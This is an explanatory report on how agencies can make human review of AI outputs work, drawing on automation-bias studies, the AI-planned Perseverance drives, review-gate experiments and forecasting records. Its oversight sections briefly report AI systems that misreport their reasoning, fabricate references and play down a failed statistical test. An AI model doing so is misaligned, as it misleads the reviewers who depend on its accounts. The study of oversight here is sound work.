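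Reading a design report is different from searching an image, but a similar effect would offset improvements in AI. If a new version of the tool halved its error rate to 1 per cent, but the reviewer's detection rate fell from 50 to 20 per cent, the agency would sign off on eight errors per 1,000 outputs instead of ten.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, they fail to act because the system didn't alert them, like the forecaster in the earlier example whose flood model issued no alert overnight. Believing that a system is reliable could cause either error. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked figures in business briefs. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure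 through in 22.5 per cent of briefs. When it had the true rate, it let none through. The result illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence about people.

Well-written text may make errors harder to notice. Readers often use clumsy writing as a clue that the author was careless or confused. Language models remove that clue because they write correct and incorrect statements equally smoothly. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluency increases automation bias, but notes that none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

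### Experiments with expert reviewers

Much of the best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can plant errors and count how many the experts catch. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. These readers could see the images and could usually rate them correctly by themselves, so lack of ability can't explain most of the drop.

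Doctors also miss errors in written drafts. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained errors, and 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal with them adequately, according to epocrates. That is a detection rate of roughly 25 to 35 per cent, even though more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. If people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, these doctors would do worse with a more reliable tool.

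Training in AI doesn't prevent people from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan, ran from June to August 2025. The doctors were free to ignore the AI's advice, which contained errors for only one of the two groups. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the group given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 14 points lower. It attributes the difference to "AI exposure", but both groups received AI advice, so the trial shows that errors in the advice harmed diagnosis, not that the doctors would have done better without AI.

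In *EduPanel* (2026), a test of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 44 per cent of planted errors and objected to 10 per cent of correct outputs. At these rates, the reviewer of 1,000 outputs would pass 11 errors, and 98 of her 107 rejections would be mistaken, so the invented numbers slightly overstated her accuracy. Noticing an error also didn't reliably lead to a correction. The experts revised their own ratings in 21 per cent of cases where the AI was wrong and in 17 per cent of cases where it was right.

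Other studies are more encouraging. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Most of the nine used online workers with little reason to care about the task, or gave experts a task unlike their own work. The evidence for bias was much weaker in studies of experts doing realistic versions of their jobs. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made their own identification before seeing the AI's answer. Members of the public then switched to a wrong answer in 9.0 per cent of cases, and cadets at the US military academy at West Point did so in 3.9 per cent. Both rates are far below the radiologists', perhaps partly because the participants had committed to an answer first, though the tasks were also very different.

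Human review can work very well when the reviewer has something to compare the output with. Someone checking a transcript can listen to the recording or remember the conversation. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in medicine, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Even so, *For the record* warns that omissions are hard to spot, and clinicians in a simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note.

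*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialists, and looks for signs that doctors copied the AI. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying in ordinary practice, but the comparison didn't measure how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors caught.

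Even experts who know the right answers can fail to review an AI's work effectively when they have too little time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in computer science and psychology to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

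### People and AI compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to test whether people and AI together outperform the better of the two working alone. To compare different tasks, it measures each effect in standard deviations, which reflect how much performance varied within an experiment.

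On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). They did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. So AI generally helped people, but people often made the AI's results worse. People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, so this is the closest large body of evidence on what a human reviewer contributes.

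The effect depended heavily on who was better at the task. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people outperformed the AI, but adding people reduced the AI's performance by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, people with 55 per cent, and the two together with 69 per cent. With photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 and the combination 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

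If this is right, reviewers add less as AI improves, unless they have information it lacks. A 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* fits the pattern. Doctors with access to a language model had a median score of 76 per cent on diagnostic cases, compared with 74 per cent for doctors without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points above the doctors without it.

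An agency shouldn't conclude that it can remove its reviewers. The effects varied greatly between experiments, all of which predate today's AI systems. About 85 per cent of the results came from tasks in which people chose from fixed options, and these showed losses. Tasks such as writing showed a gain of 0.19 that was not statistically significant. The averages are also a poor guide to rare disasters. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she stops the one error that would destroy a spacecraft, though someone would have to show that she does.

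### Whether explanations help

Explanations of an AI's output may not help reviewers catch more errors, although policymakers often hope they will. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor stated confidence levels significantly affected how well humans and AI performed together. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify.

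An AI's explanation may not help a reviewer catch errors, because it is more text from the same source. Mitchell and colleagues note that AI agents may describe reasoning that did not determine what they did, so a reviewer who finds the reasoning sound has learned little. Explanations that make checking easier are more promising. If a summary gives the page on which a figure appears, the reviewer can look it up in seconds. In Lijo's model, this reduces κ, the time it takes to find an error, which lowers both the number of missed errors and the total cost. But the reviewer has to open the page, and people who take a citation as a sign of accuracy may not.

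### Green's critique of oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents that require or recommend such oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some protect officials' discretion, and others call for "meaningful" oversight. Most research suggests that people can't do what these policies require of them, and Green argued that all three approaches fail for this reason.

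A superficial approval can easily satisfy a rule against purely automated decisions. Letting people override algorithms doesn't necessarily improve results, since they tend to do so in the wrong cases. London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges often overrode risk scores that recommended releasing a defendant, typically in ways that increased detention or racial disparities. None of the policies defined meaningful oversight, and Green found little support for its usual components. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify, and in one study, showing people how a model worked made them worse at detecting its errors.

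His second criticism is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it gives officials a false sense of security about a flawed system and shifts blame to junior staff. He would require an agency to publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and to obtain public approval, before it uses an algorithm. OMB's M-25-21 requires "suitable" oversight but no such evidence.

Green's conclusion is strongest for the decisions he studied, mostly predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will offend again. A judge can't check such a prediction before acting on it, and may never learn whether someone she detained would have offended. An engineer can often test a design before anyone depends on it. Green also acknowledged an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His evidence justifies requiring an agency to prove that its reviewers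 catch errors, but it doesn't establish that reviewers are always unable to catch them.

### The argument that human review is incoherent

Relins and Birks make a more radical objection in a July 2026 preprint, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. Drawing on policing, they argue that human review makes sense for narrow AI but is "conceptually incoherent" for many uses of general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that attempt any task a user can describe.

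A narrow system does one defined job, such as estimating the probability that two photographs show the same person. Developers have measured its error rate, and the officer who receives the result adds information the system lacks, such as the fact that the suspect was in prison that day. She only has to check whether the result makes sense in a wider context, not how the system produced it.

When a general-purpose system summarises a case file, it does analysis that a police officer would otherwise have done. To find an error in the summary, she must either know the correct analysis already, in which case she didn't need the AI, or work it out herself, which repeats the work the AI was supposed to save. Relins and Birks conclude that an agency can't have both the full saving in work and meaningful review, and must give up some of one to gain more of the other. They recommend that police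 forces pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there is adequate evidence about how it behaves in specific tasks.

Relins and Birks's account is probably too favorable to narrow AI. The suggestions that misled the radiologists in Dratsch's study were of the narrow kind, and so was London's facial recognition. In both cases, people had other evidence and gave it too little weight. The difference Relins and Birks identify still matters, because a reviewer of narrow AI at least has something of her own to contribute.

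### Replies to the argument

Finding an answer can take much longer than checking it. A satellite operator may need a long search to find a manoeuvre that avoids one object without approaching another, but can check a proposed manoeuvre with one screening run. A tool that proposes the manoeuvre therefore saves time, even if the operator could have found it without AI. Relins and Birks treat an AI tool as redundant if its user could have produced the analysis, which is true only when checking the analysis takes about as long as producing it.

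A reviewer can also reject an analysis without knowing the right one. If a report shows a river's flow as higher downstream than upstream, with no tributary in between, a hydrologist can tell that something needs explaining without estimating either flow herself. One such contradiction is enough to stop the report, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the report is correct.

A programmer can run tests on AI-written code in seconds, but Relins and Birks cite research by Rein (2025) in which code that passed its tests was frequently still unfit for use. A quick check like this covers only what its designer thought to test. Mitchell and colleagues report that even experienced developers sometimes assume code is correct because it passes its tests.

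An agency can check a system without repeating every analysis by thoroughly testing a random sample of outputs and estimating the error rate for the rest. If 300 sampled outputs contain no errors, the agency can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent. But sampling doesn't find errors in unsampled outputs, and the estimate may stop being valid if the model or the work changes.

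*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) argues that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable, and it offers experimental support for oversight of general-purpose AI. Three experts assessed 280 runs for critical defects without knowing which version of the research process had produced each result. A run counted as a success in containing failure if the supervising researcher detected a design flaw and refused to approve publication. This is a fair test of whether people can stop unreliable work, but a poor test of whether review preserves the time savings, since a researcher who rejected everything would have a perfect record.

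These replies show that Relins and Birks's argument doesn't apply to every use of general-purpose AI. It remains strong when a reviewer has no quick way to check outputs and each one matters too much to check only a sample.

### Agency tasks on each side

An agency can apply the distinction by asking what a reviewer could check without redoing the work, and which errors that check would miss.

| Task | Quickest useful check | What it can miss |
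|---|---|---|
| Satellite manoeuvre | Screen the new path against the catalogue | Other operators' unannounced manoeuvres |
| Pressure tank design | Recalculate the stresses and test a tank | Faults that appear only after long use |
| Computer code | Run tests | Behaviour that no test covers |
| Tree count | Recount a sample of plots | Local errors outside the sample |
| Smoke alert | Look at the flagged patch of the image | Fires the AI did not flag |
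| Summary of forty papers | Look up each claim in its source | Findings the summary left out |
| Launch readiness summary | Trace each stated risk to its record | Risks the tool did not raise |
| Critique of a grant proposal | Read the proposal | Little, but this repeats most of the work |

A reviewer is clearly well placed to check the manoeuvre and the tank, because she can test the result against calculations or physical evidence that didn't come from the AI. The same is true of code only as far as its tests cover it. She is poorly placed to check the grant critique, because she can't judge whether a criticism is fair without forming her own view of the proposal.

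With smoke alerts, paper summaries and readiness summaries, a reviewer can quickly check what the AI reported but has to search the original material to find what it left out. An analyst can dismiss a false smoke alert in seconds but would have to examine every image to find every missed fire. A toxicologist can confirm every claim in a summary without noticing that it omits the one paper that found harm at a low dose. If she is to be accountable for the summary's completeness, as Salvagnini expected NASA's staff to be, her agency has to give her time to search the forty papers herself and include that time when it calculates whether the tool saves any.

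## How to build a review step that works

A reviewer is more likely to catch errors if she has information the AI lacked, can leave routine comparisons to software and can stop the work. Reviewers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had at least the first two advantages in December 2025, when its Perseverance rover drove the first AI-planned routes on another planet.

### The AI-planned drives on Mars

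Because of the signal delay, rover drivers plan each of Perseverance's drives in advance. They study the terrain and mark out a route as a series of waypoints, fixed positions where the rover starts on new instructions. Waypoints are usually no more than 100 metres apart. A mistake can be permanent, as when the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

Engineers had Claude, a general-purpose AI model made by Anthropic, plan the drives of 8 and 10 December. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the model analysed high-resolution images from a camera orbiting Mars and data on the slope of the ground. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then generated a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers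 first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, critiqued its draft and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a programming language developed for an earlier Mars mission.

The engineers then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL says this was to make sure the instructions were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic says the simulation also checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. These are different checks, since a valid command can still send a rover into sand. A simulation can predict only the hazards in its terrain data, so if the data showed firm ground where there was soft sand, every variable could look normal.

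Rover drivers also reviewed the route, and Anthropic says they needed to make only minor changes. In the one example it gives, the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. The drivers had ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, that showed the ripples more clearly, so they split that stretch of the route more precisely. The human review added something because the drivers had these extra images. With only the orbital images, they might well have approved the original route.

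JPL says the AI used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on, which is hard to reconcile with this example. JPL may have meant only the orbital data. JPL also says the AI created the route without input from human planners, which can be true only of the draft.

After the plan reached Mars, the rover's navigation software, AutoNav, steered around obstacles between the waypoints. The rover covered 210 metres on the first drive and 246 metres on the second. The Straits Times' *NASA’s Perseverance rover breaks record for off-planet driving on Mars* quotes the project manager, Steven Lee, as saying that the rover takes stereo images of the ground ahead, builds a three-dimensional map and selects the safest path towards its goal. AutoNav therefore had more recent, closer-range information than Claude or the drivers. But it maps only what is visible from the rover's position and can't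 plan far ahead, so it might avoid every rock in a corridor that was a poor choice from the start.

### What JPL and Anthropic did not publish

Neither organisation published how long the drivers spent on their review, how many waypoints they changed or how often Claude's plans contained errors. Anthropic says the engineers were testing whether Claude could plan as accurately as a person, but it gives no accuracy figure for either. Two successful drives are weak evidence, because two in a row would succeed 81 per cent of the time even if one plan in ten led to serious trouble. Their success also depended on the drivers' changes and on AutoNav, so it doesn't show how good Claude's drafts were.

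Anthropic reports that the engineers estimate using Claude in this way would halve route-planning time. It does not say whether the estimate includes preparing the data, reviewing the draft and correcting it. The evidence is firmer for a different system, a mission planner that has run on the rover itself since late 2023. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) describes a paper that found this planner had raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10 per cent. That gain is smaller, but it comes from a system in regular service, while the halved planning time is a forecast based on a demonstration.

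The method does not seem to have become routine. In October 2026, Vandi Verma, JPL's chief engineer for robotic operations, described the team as still "exploring" generative tools to steer AutoNav along longer routes (*Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*, 2026). There appears to be no public report of a third AI-planned drive.

### The parts of a review step

A review gate is a point at which work cannot proceed until a named person has examined specified evidence and made a decision. The decision has to be specific. For example, a driver should be asked to send a route, change it or plan a shorter drive by hand, rather than just to "review the route". In their three-month study of university tutors, Faas and colleagues argue that a gate provides no oversight if people approve work out of habit.

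The reviewer should see the evidence before the AI's answer, so she can form her own view. A rover driver could mark the dangerous patches on the ground-level images before looking at the proposed route. This takes longer than glancing at a finished plan, and managers may be tempted to skip it. It also fails if the AI selected the evidence, because the reviewer won't see what the AI left out.

An independent check uses information or methods that the AI did not use, so it can make different mistakes. The drivers' review was independent because it used ground-level images. Claude's critique of its own draft was not, because it used the same model and the same images as the draft. Self-criticism may remove careless slips, but a model that has mistaken sand for rock is likely to make the same mistake again.

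Software should do the checks that are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result. It can confirm that every command is valid and every value is within its limits, without the mistakes people make when they get tired. A pass covers only what someone programmed the software to check. Someone should also examine the checks, particularly if an AI model wrote them, since it may have built the same misunderstanding into both the work and the checks.

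The agency should measure how long a careful review takes and allow that much time for each one. It then has to limit the number of items each reviewer receives, because reviewers can't take the allotted time if the queue doubles and no staff are added. Some items will need longer than average, so a reviewer must be able to hold one back without falling behind on the rest.

A reviewer also needs the power to refuse without penalty. Many organisations allow refusal but make it much more work than approval, for example by requiring a written justification only for refusals. An agency can ask for a short reason for either decision. It can also keep an alternative ready, such as a route that a person has planned, so that refusing the AI's work doesn't mean losing the day's drive.

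The last part is a record of what the reviewer examined. A later investigator can't learn from a signature and a date whether a driver opened the ground-level images. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains that drivers use an animation of the 10 December drive to understand why the rover chose one path over others. A record of the review would help explain the reviewers' choices in the same way, by listing the images they used, the changes they made and anything they did not check. It should be brief so that writing it doesn't use up the time for checking.

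### An experiment with review gates

The June 2026 paper *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* tested several of these parts together on AI systems that carry out social science studies from the first question to the draft paper. It compared two versions of the workflow, which used the same AI model and identical prompts for the reasoning steps they shared.

In the controlled version, fixed programs prepared the data and calculated the statistics. A researcher had to approve the research question, then the study design, then publication. The researcher could not see the final estimates before approving the design, so an exciting result could not influence that decision. In the uncontrolled version, the AI wrote its own code for the data and statistics, and the work moved from one stage to the next automatically.

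Each version ran 100 times, 25 on each of four datasets. Critical failures occurred in 72 per cent of the uncontrolled runs and 16 per cent of the controlled ones. Fabricated content, such as references to papers that do not exist, was the main fault in 21 uncontrolled runs and three controlled ones. The gap was widest for Chinese population registers from the Qing dynasty, where the failure rates were 88 and 16 per cent. The researchers suggest that human control helps most with material unlike the AI's training data, but they could not observe what that data contained.

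The main experiment changed the gates and the fixed programs together, so it can't separate their effects. A further 80 runs on two of the datasets did so:

| | With human gates | Without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs handled data and statistics | 4 of 20 runs failed | 7 of 20 runs failed |
| AI-written code handled data and statistics | 9 of 20 runs failed | 14 of 20 runs failed |

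The row totals show that the fixed programs cut failures from 23 in 40 runs to 11. The column totals show that the gates cut them from 21 to 13, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance with so few runs. The case for deterministic checks is therefore stronger than the case for the gates, although the paper's title credits people.

The failure rates also leave out flawed studies that the supervising researcher refused to publish. The study design did not meet the standard for a causal claim in 35 per cent of the controlled runs, more than twice the overall failure rate of 16 per cent. Presumably the researcher stopped many of these runs, but the paper doesn't report how many. An agency would need that number to judge how much useful work the process produces.

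One run shows how a fixed test, AI review and human approval can support each other. The AI proposed to estimate how a Chinese rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation in the body by comparing rural residents with city dwellers before and after the scheme began. This comparison is valid only if the two groups were following similar trends beforehand, and a fixed statistical test found that they were not. In early drafts, the AI understated the problem and tried to work around it, but later rounds of AI review treated it as serious, and the researcher refused to approve publication. The AI could play down the test result but could not remove it, and the approval gate gave the researcher the power to act on it.

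The paper also includes a mathematical model of how a supervisor should divide her effort between a gate and general oversight of the whole workflow. With simpler symbols, the best share to spend at the gate is:

g = (1/a) × ln(c × n × a / z)

In this formula, a is how much good the reviewer's effort does at the gate, z is how much it does in general oversight, n is the number of candidate outputs the AI generates, and c measures how similar those outputs are in quality. More candidates justify more effort at the gate. If c × n × a is no greater than z, the best share of effort to spend at the gate is zero, and the agency shouldn't have a gate at that step. This is a good reason not to put gates everywhere, but the experiment did not measure these quantities, so an agency can't use the formula to decide how many reviewers to hire.

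The researchers acknowledge that they did not observe how long people spent at the stopping points, what they looked at, or whether different researchers would have made different decisions. The results support building a workflow with firm stopping points and fixed calculations, but they don't show what a person must do at a stopping point to make it useful.

### What reviewers do with their time

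In their 2025 co-design workshops, Faas and colleagues gave twelve specialists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers. They asked the specialists to judge whether the AI was marking validly and to identify possible errors, but most began to mark the answers again themselves and compare the results. One psychologist said the layout of the answers had brought back old marking habits.

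After the task, participants suggested checking only some of the answers. One option was to check unusual answers and those with full marks or none, where they expected the AI to do worse. Another was to check the answers of students who had narrowly failed, where an error would do the most harm. Both are reasonable, but they would find different errors, so an agency should decide which errors it wants to find. Otherwise, some reviewers may pick the answers that are easiest or most fun to check, as several participants suggested.

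The groups then sketched better interfaces on paper. Some wanted to see how confident the AI was in each mark, so that they could start with the least certain. This helps only if the AI is wrong more often when its confidence is low, which an agency can test first. Faas and colleagues also suggest providing a button to change a mark but none to accept it, so that reviewers don't feel obliged to judge every answer. That is sensible for a large batch of low-stakes items but would be a bad choice for rover routes or pressure tanks, because nobody could tell whether the reviewer had examined an item or skipped it. The workshops did not test whether any of these designs helped people find more errors.

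The three-month study, published in October 2026, tried out changes in a working system. The tutors' AI assistant had 2,493 interactions with students, far too many to review as they happened. After two months, Faas and colleagues added six features:

- a filter for choosing conversations
- a way to save conversations for later
- comments on the tutors' own feedback
- a page for sharing conversations with other tutors
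- messages to students
- a revision of the assistant's instructions based on the tutors' feedback

The tutors most valued the filter, which let them choose more stimulating conversations, and the sharing page, which gave them a sense of community. An agency that copied the filter would still have to assign some items at random, because the items a reviewer finds interesting are not a fair sample of the system's errors.

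The tutors also contradicted one another and sometimes themselves. One noticed that they had called something a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that better screens can't solve this, because nobody had decided exactly how the assistant should behave. Without that decision, there is also no agreed list of errors, so nobody can measure how many a reviewer catches. Engineers often already have a standard to check against, such as a required safety margin, but a reviewer judging whether a research summary is balanced usually doesn't.

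Some tutors said the best part of the task was learning from the assistant's answers. Faas and colleagues warn that this could make the tutors' judgement depend on the system they were supposed to assess. An agency could reduce this risk by having reviewers regularly do some of the work without AI, which would also keep them in practice.

The eight tutors used the new features for only about three weeks, and the study measured their experience of the work rather than the errors they found. The study is better evidence of why reviewers lose interest than of how to make them accurate.

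### How to test a review step

The most direct test of a review step is to plant errors. Someone who knows the work puts realistic mistakes into a few AI outputs, sends them through the normal queue without warning, and counts how many mistakes the reviewers catch. Airport security services test their screeners in a similar way, using software that adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real luggage. The agency must track every planted error and remove any that reviewers miss before the work is used.

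If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the detection rate is 70 per cent, but with a sample this small the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 56 to 81 per cent. The agency should also count different kinds of error separately. Reviewers might catch nearly every wrong number but hardly any missing loads, and a combined rate would hide the difference. The test will overstate their detection rate if the planted errors are too obvious, or so frequent that reviewers expect them and search harder.

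Many agencies could more easily measure the override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject. This number is misleading by itself. Suppose a tool gets 20 of 1,000 designs wrong. One engineer rejects those 20, and another rejects 20 at random and probably catches none of the errors. Both have an override rate of 2 per cent. A falling rate could mean that the tool has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking the outputs. To interpret the override rate, the agency needs an independent expert to examine a sample of both rejected and approved outputs, without knowing which are which.

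The time a reviewer spends on each item is useful mainly for detecting reviews that can't have happened. If an engineer approved a 60-page analysis in 90 seconds, she didn't read it. An hour with the file open proves much less, since she may have been answering email. Comparing the times for different items is more informative. A reviewer who takes four minutes over every design, simple or complicated, is probably following a routine. Managers shouldn't turn the time into a target, or staff will leave files open longer.

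None of these measures shows whether using AI with a reviewer is better than the alternatives. To find out, the agency needs to compare similar tasks done by people alone, by the AI alone and by the AI with review, counting both errors and total hours. It should assign the tasks at random, because otherwise staff may give the AI the easy ones. JPL could run such a comparison on paper, without risking the rover. Drivers would plan some routes without Claude, and other drivers would then compare the two plans for each stretch without knowing who or what produced them.

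Rare errors are difficult to study this way. An agency would need about 2,300 tasks in each group to distinguish reliably between error rates of 2 per cent and 1 per cent. An office that designs 100 parts a year will not have that many in any practical period, so it will have to rely mostly on planted errors and past cases with known answers.

### A specification for structural analysis

Suppose an agency's engineers use an AI tool to design metal brackets that hold instruments on a research aircraft. The tool reads a load sheet, builds a computer model of the bracket, calculates the stresses and drafts a report. The agency's policy is that "a human will review all outputs". The table compares that policy with a fuller specification, using invented numbers where a real agency would use its own measurements.

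| Matter to settle | "A human will review all outputs" | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Not stated | Release the drawing for manufacture, or return it |
| Reviewer | "A human" | A structural engineer, named on the job sheet, who did not run the tool |
| Scope | "All outputs" | Every bracket whose failure could injure someone or damage the aircraft, and a random tenth of the rest |
| Evidence before the answer | Not stated | The reviewer reads the original load sheet and drawing, and writes down her own estimate of the highest stress, before she opens the tool's report |
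| Checks by code | Not stated | Material properties match the agency's database, forces balance, and the result stays within 5 per cent when the model uses finer detail |
| Independent check | Not stated | The tool's stress is within 20 per cent of the reviewer's estimate, or she can explain the difference; technicians load-test the first bracket of each new design |
| Time | Not stated | 90 minutes for each bracket, and no more than four brackets a day |
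| Refusal | Not stated | The drawing stays on hold; only the chief engineer, who does not manage the schedule, can overrule her, and must give written reasons |
| Record | Not stated | The tool's version and inputs, the reviewer's estimate, her reasons, and anything she did not examine |
| Test of the review | Not stated | Two planted errors a month; if reviewers miss more than one in any three months, the agency suspends the tool and investigates |

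The sentence is stricter than the specification in one respect, because it covers every output. Under the specification, most low-risk brackets get only the automatic checks, so that reviewers have enough time for the dangerous ones. An agency that can't accept this needs more reviewers or fewer AI-designed brackets.

A single mistake shows how the parts work together. Suppose the load sheet gives a force of 540 pounds, which is about 2,400 newtons, but the tool reads it as 540 newtons. The bracket is a flat bar, fixed at one end, with the force at the other. Its highest stress is:

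σ = 6FL / (bh²)

Here F is the force, L is the length of the bar, b is its width and h is its thickness. For a bar 100 millimetres long, 40 wide and 10 thick, the tool calculates a stress of 81 megapascals. A common aircraft aluminium begins to bend permanently at about 275 megapascals, so the bracket looks very safe. With the correct force, the stress is 360 megapascals and the bracket will bend permanently.

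All the automatic checks pass. The material is right, the forces in the model balance because the same wrong force appears throughout, and modelling in finer detail doesn't change the answer. A reviewer who took the force from the tool's report would also calculate 81 and agree with it. The reviewer who worked from the original load sheet has already written down 360, so she sees the discrepancy as soon as she opens the report. She would still have complied with "a human will review all outputs" if she had only read the report, found it clear and consistent, and signed it.

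## Weather forecasting: what people add to automated guidance

Weather forecasters soon find out whether they were right, and the US National Weather Service has compared their accuracy with that of automated guidance since 1966. That record makes forecasting one of the best fields for studying what people add to automated guidance.

### From guidance to warning

The National Hurricane Center (NHC), the Weather Service's hurricane office, issues a forecast every six hours for each active storm in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. Each forecast gives the storm's expected position and strongest winds at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead.

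Forecasters start with guidance, the output of many computer models. Physics-based models solve equations for the movement of the atmosphere, which requires a supercomputer. AI models estimate what comes next from patterns in decades of past weather. An ensemble is a set of slightly different runs of the same model, and the spread between them indicates how uncertain the forecast is. A consensus aid combines the forecasts of several models, in the simplest case by averaging them. HCCA, a more elaborate aid, gives more weight to models with good past results and is designed to remove their usual errors.

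Forecasters publish three hours after each cycle starts, according to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). In the 12:00 UTC cycle, the forecast is due at 15:00, but the main US physics-based model, the Global Forecast System (GFS), doesn't finish until about 16:00. Forecasters therefore use the 06:00 run, and software shifts its predicted track to match the storm's actual position at 12:00.

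The forecaster decides which guidance to follow, and how closely, and writes the official forecast. The National Hurricane Center also decides whether to warn the public. It issues a watch about 48 hours before it expects a storm surge or tropical-storm-force winds to arrive, and a warning about 36 hours before. Local officials then decide whether to order an evacuation.

### How to score a forecast

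After a storm, analysts use all available data to reconstruct its path and strength. The track error is the distance between the forecast position and the reconstructed one, and the intensity error is the difference in wind speed.

Average errors are hard to compare between years because some storms are easier to predict than others. NHC therefore also calculates skill, the improvement over a simple baseline:

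Skill (%) = 100 × (b − f) / b

Here f is the forecast's error and b is the error of a baseline that uses only the storm's recent behaviour and how past storms behaved. In the Atlantic in 2025, the average error of official 48-hour forecasts was 53 nautical miles and that of the baseline was 191, so the skill was 72 per cent.

Heavy rain needs a different measure. It is so uncommon that a forecaster who never predicted it would be right on most days. The threat score ignores those easy successes:

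Threat score = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

Suppose an inch of rain falls at ten places. If the forecaster predicted that much at six of them, and also at four places that got less, her score is 6 / (6 + 4 + 4), or 0.43.

### The record for rain and temperature

The Weather Prediction Center, another Weather Service office, produces national forecasts of rain and temperature. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (2014), Novak, Bailey and colleagues compared its forecasters with the guidance they had used. Over the previous two decades, the forecasters' threat score for an inch of rain in the coming day was 20 to 40 per cent better than that of two US physics-based models. The forecasters' margin over the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) was smaller, at 5 to 15 per cent, but it nearly doubled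 in five years.

Meanwhile, the models were improving quickly. The GFS score rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012. At its long-term rate of improvement, the model would have needed about 13 more years to match the forecasters. An earlier study had put the gap at 14 years in 2001, so the forecasters had kept about the same lead. Part of that lead came from publishing five hours after the GFS results became available, which meant the forecasters could use newer observations.

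For maximum temperature, the forecasters' advantage over statistical guidance based on the GFS shrank over 30 years, then recovered to about 5 per cent in the last seven. Novak and colleagues suggest that new software may have helped by letting forecasters choose how much weight to give each model. The forecasters' preliminary temperature forecasts were 4 to 5 per cent more accurate than guidance that came out four hours later, so timing can't explain all of their advantage.

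The forecasters did much worse against the best guidance. For rain, a bias-corrected automated ensemble was about as good as the forecasters, even for extreme falls of three inches in a day. For temperatures five to seven days ahead, ECMWF's corrected ensemble was significantly better than the forecasters. Novak and colleagues concluded that claiming human superiority was premature until forecasters could beat guidance of this quality.

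The method for correcting temperatures also shows where a person might still help. Each day, software updates its estimate of a model's bias:

New bias = (1 − w) × old bias + w × today's error

The centre set w at 0.02. If a model has been 2 degrees too warm on average and is 12 degrees too warm today, the estimated bias rises only to 2.2 degrees. The method removes steady errors well but hardly responds to a sudden large one, which a forecaster may be able to anticipate.

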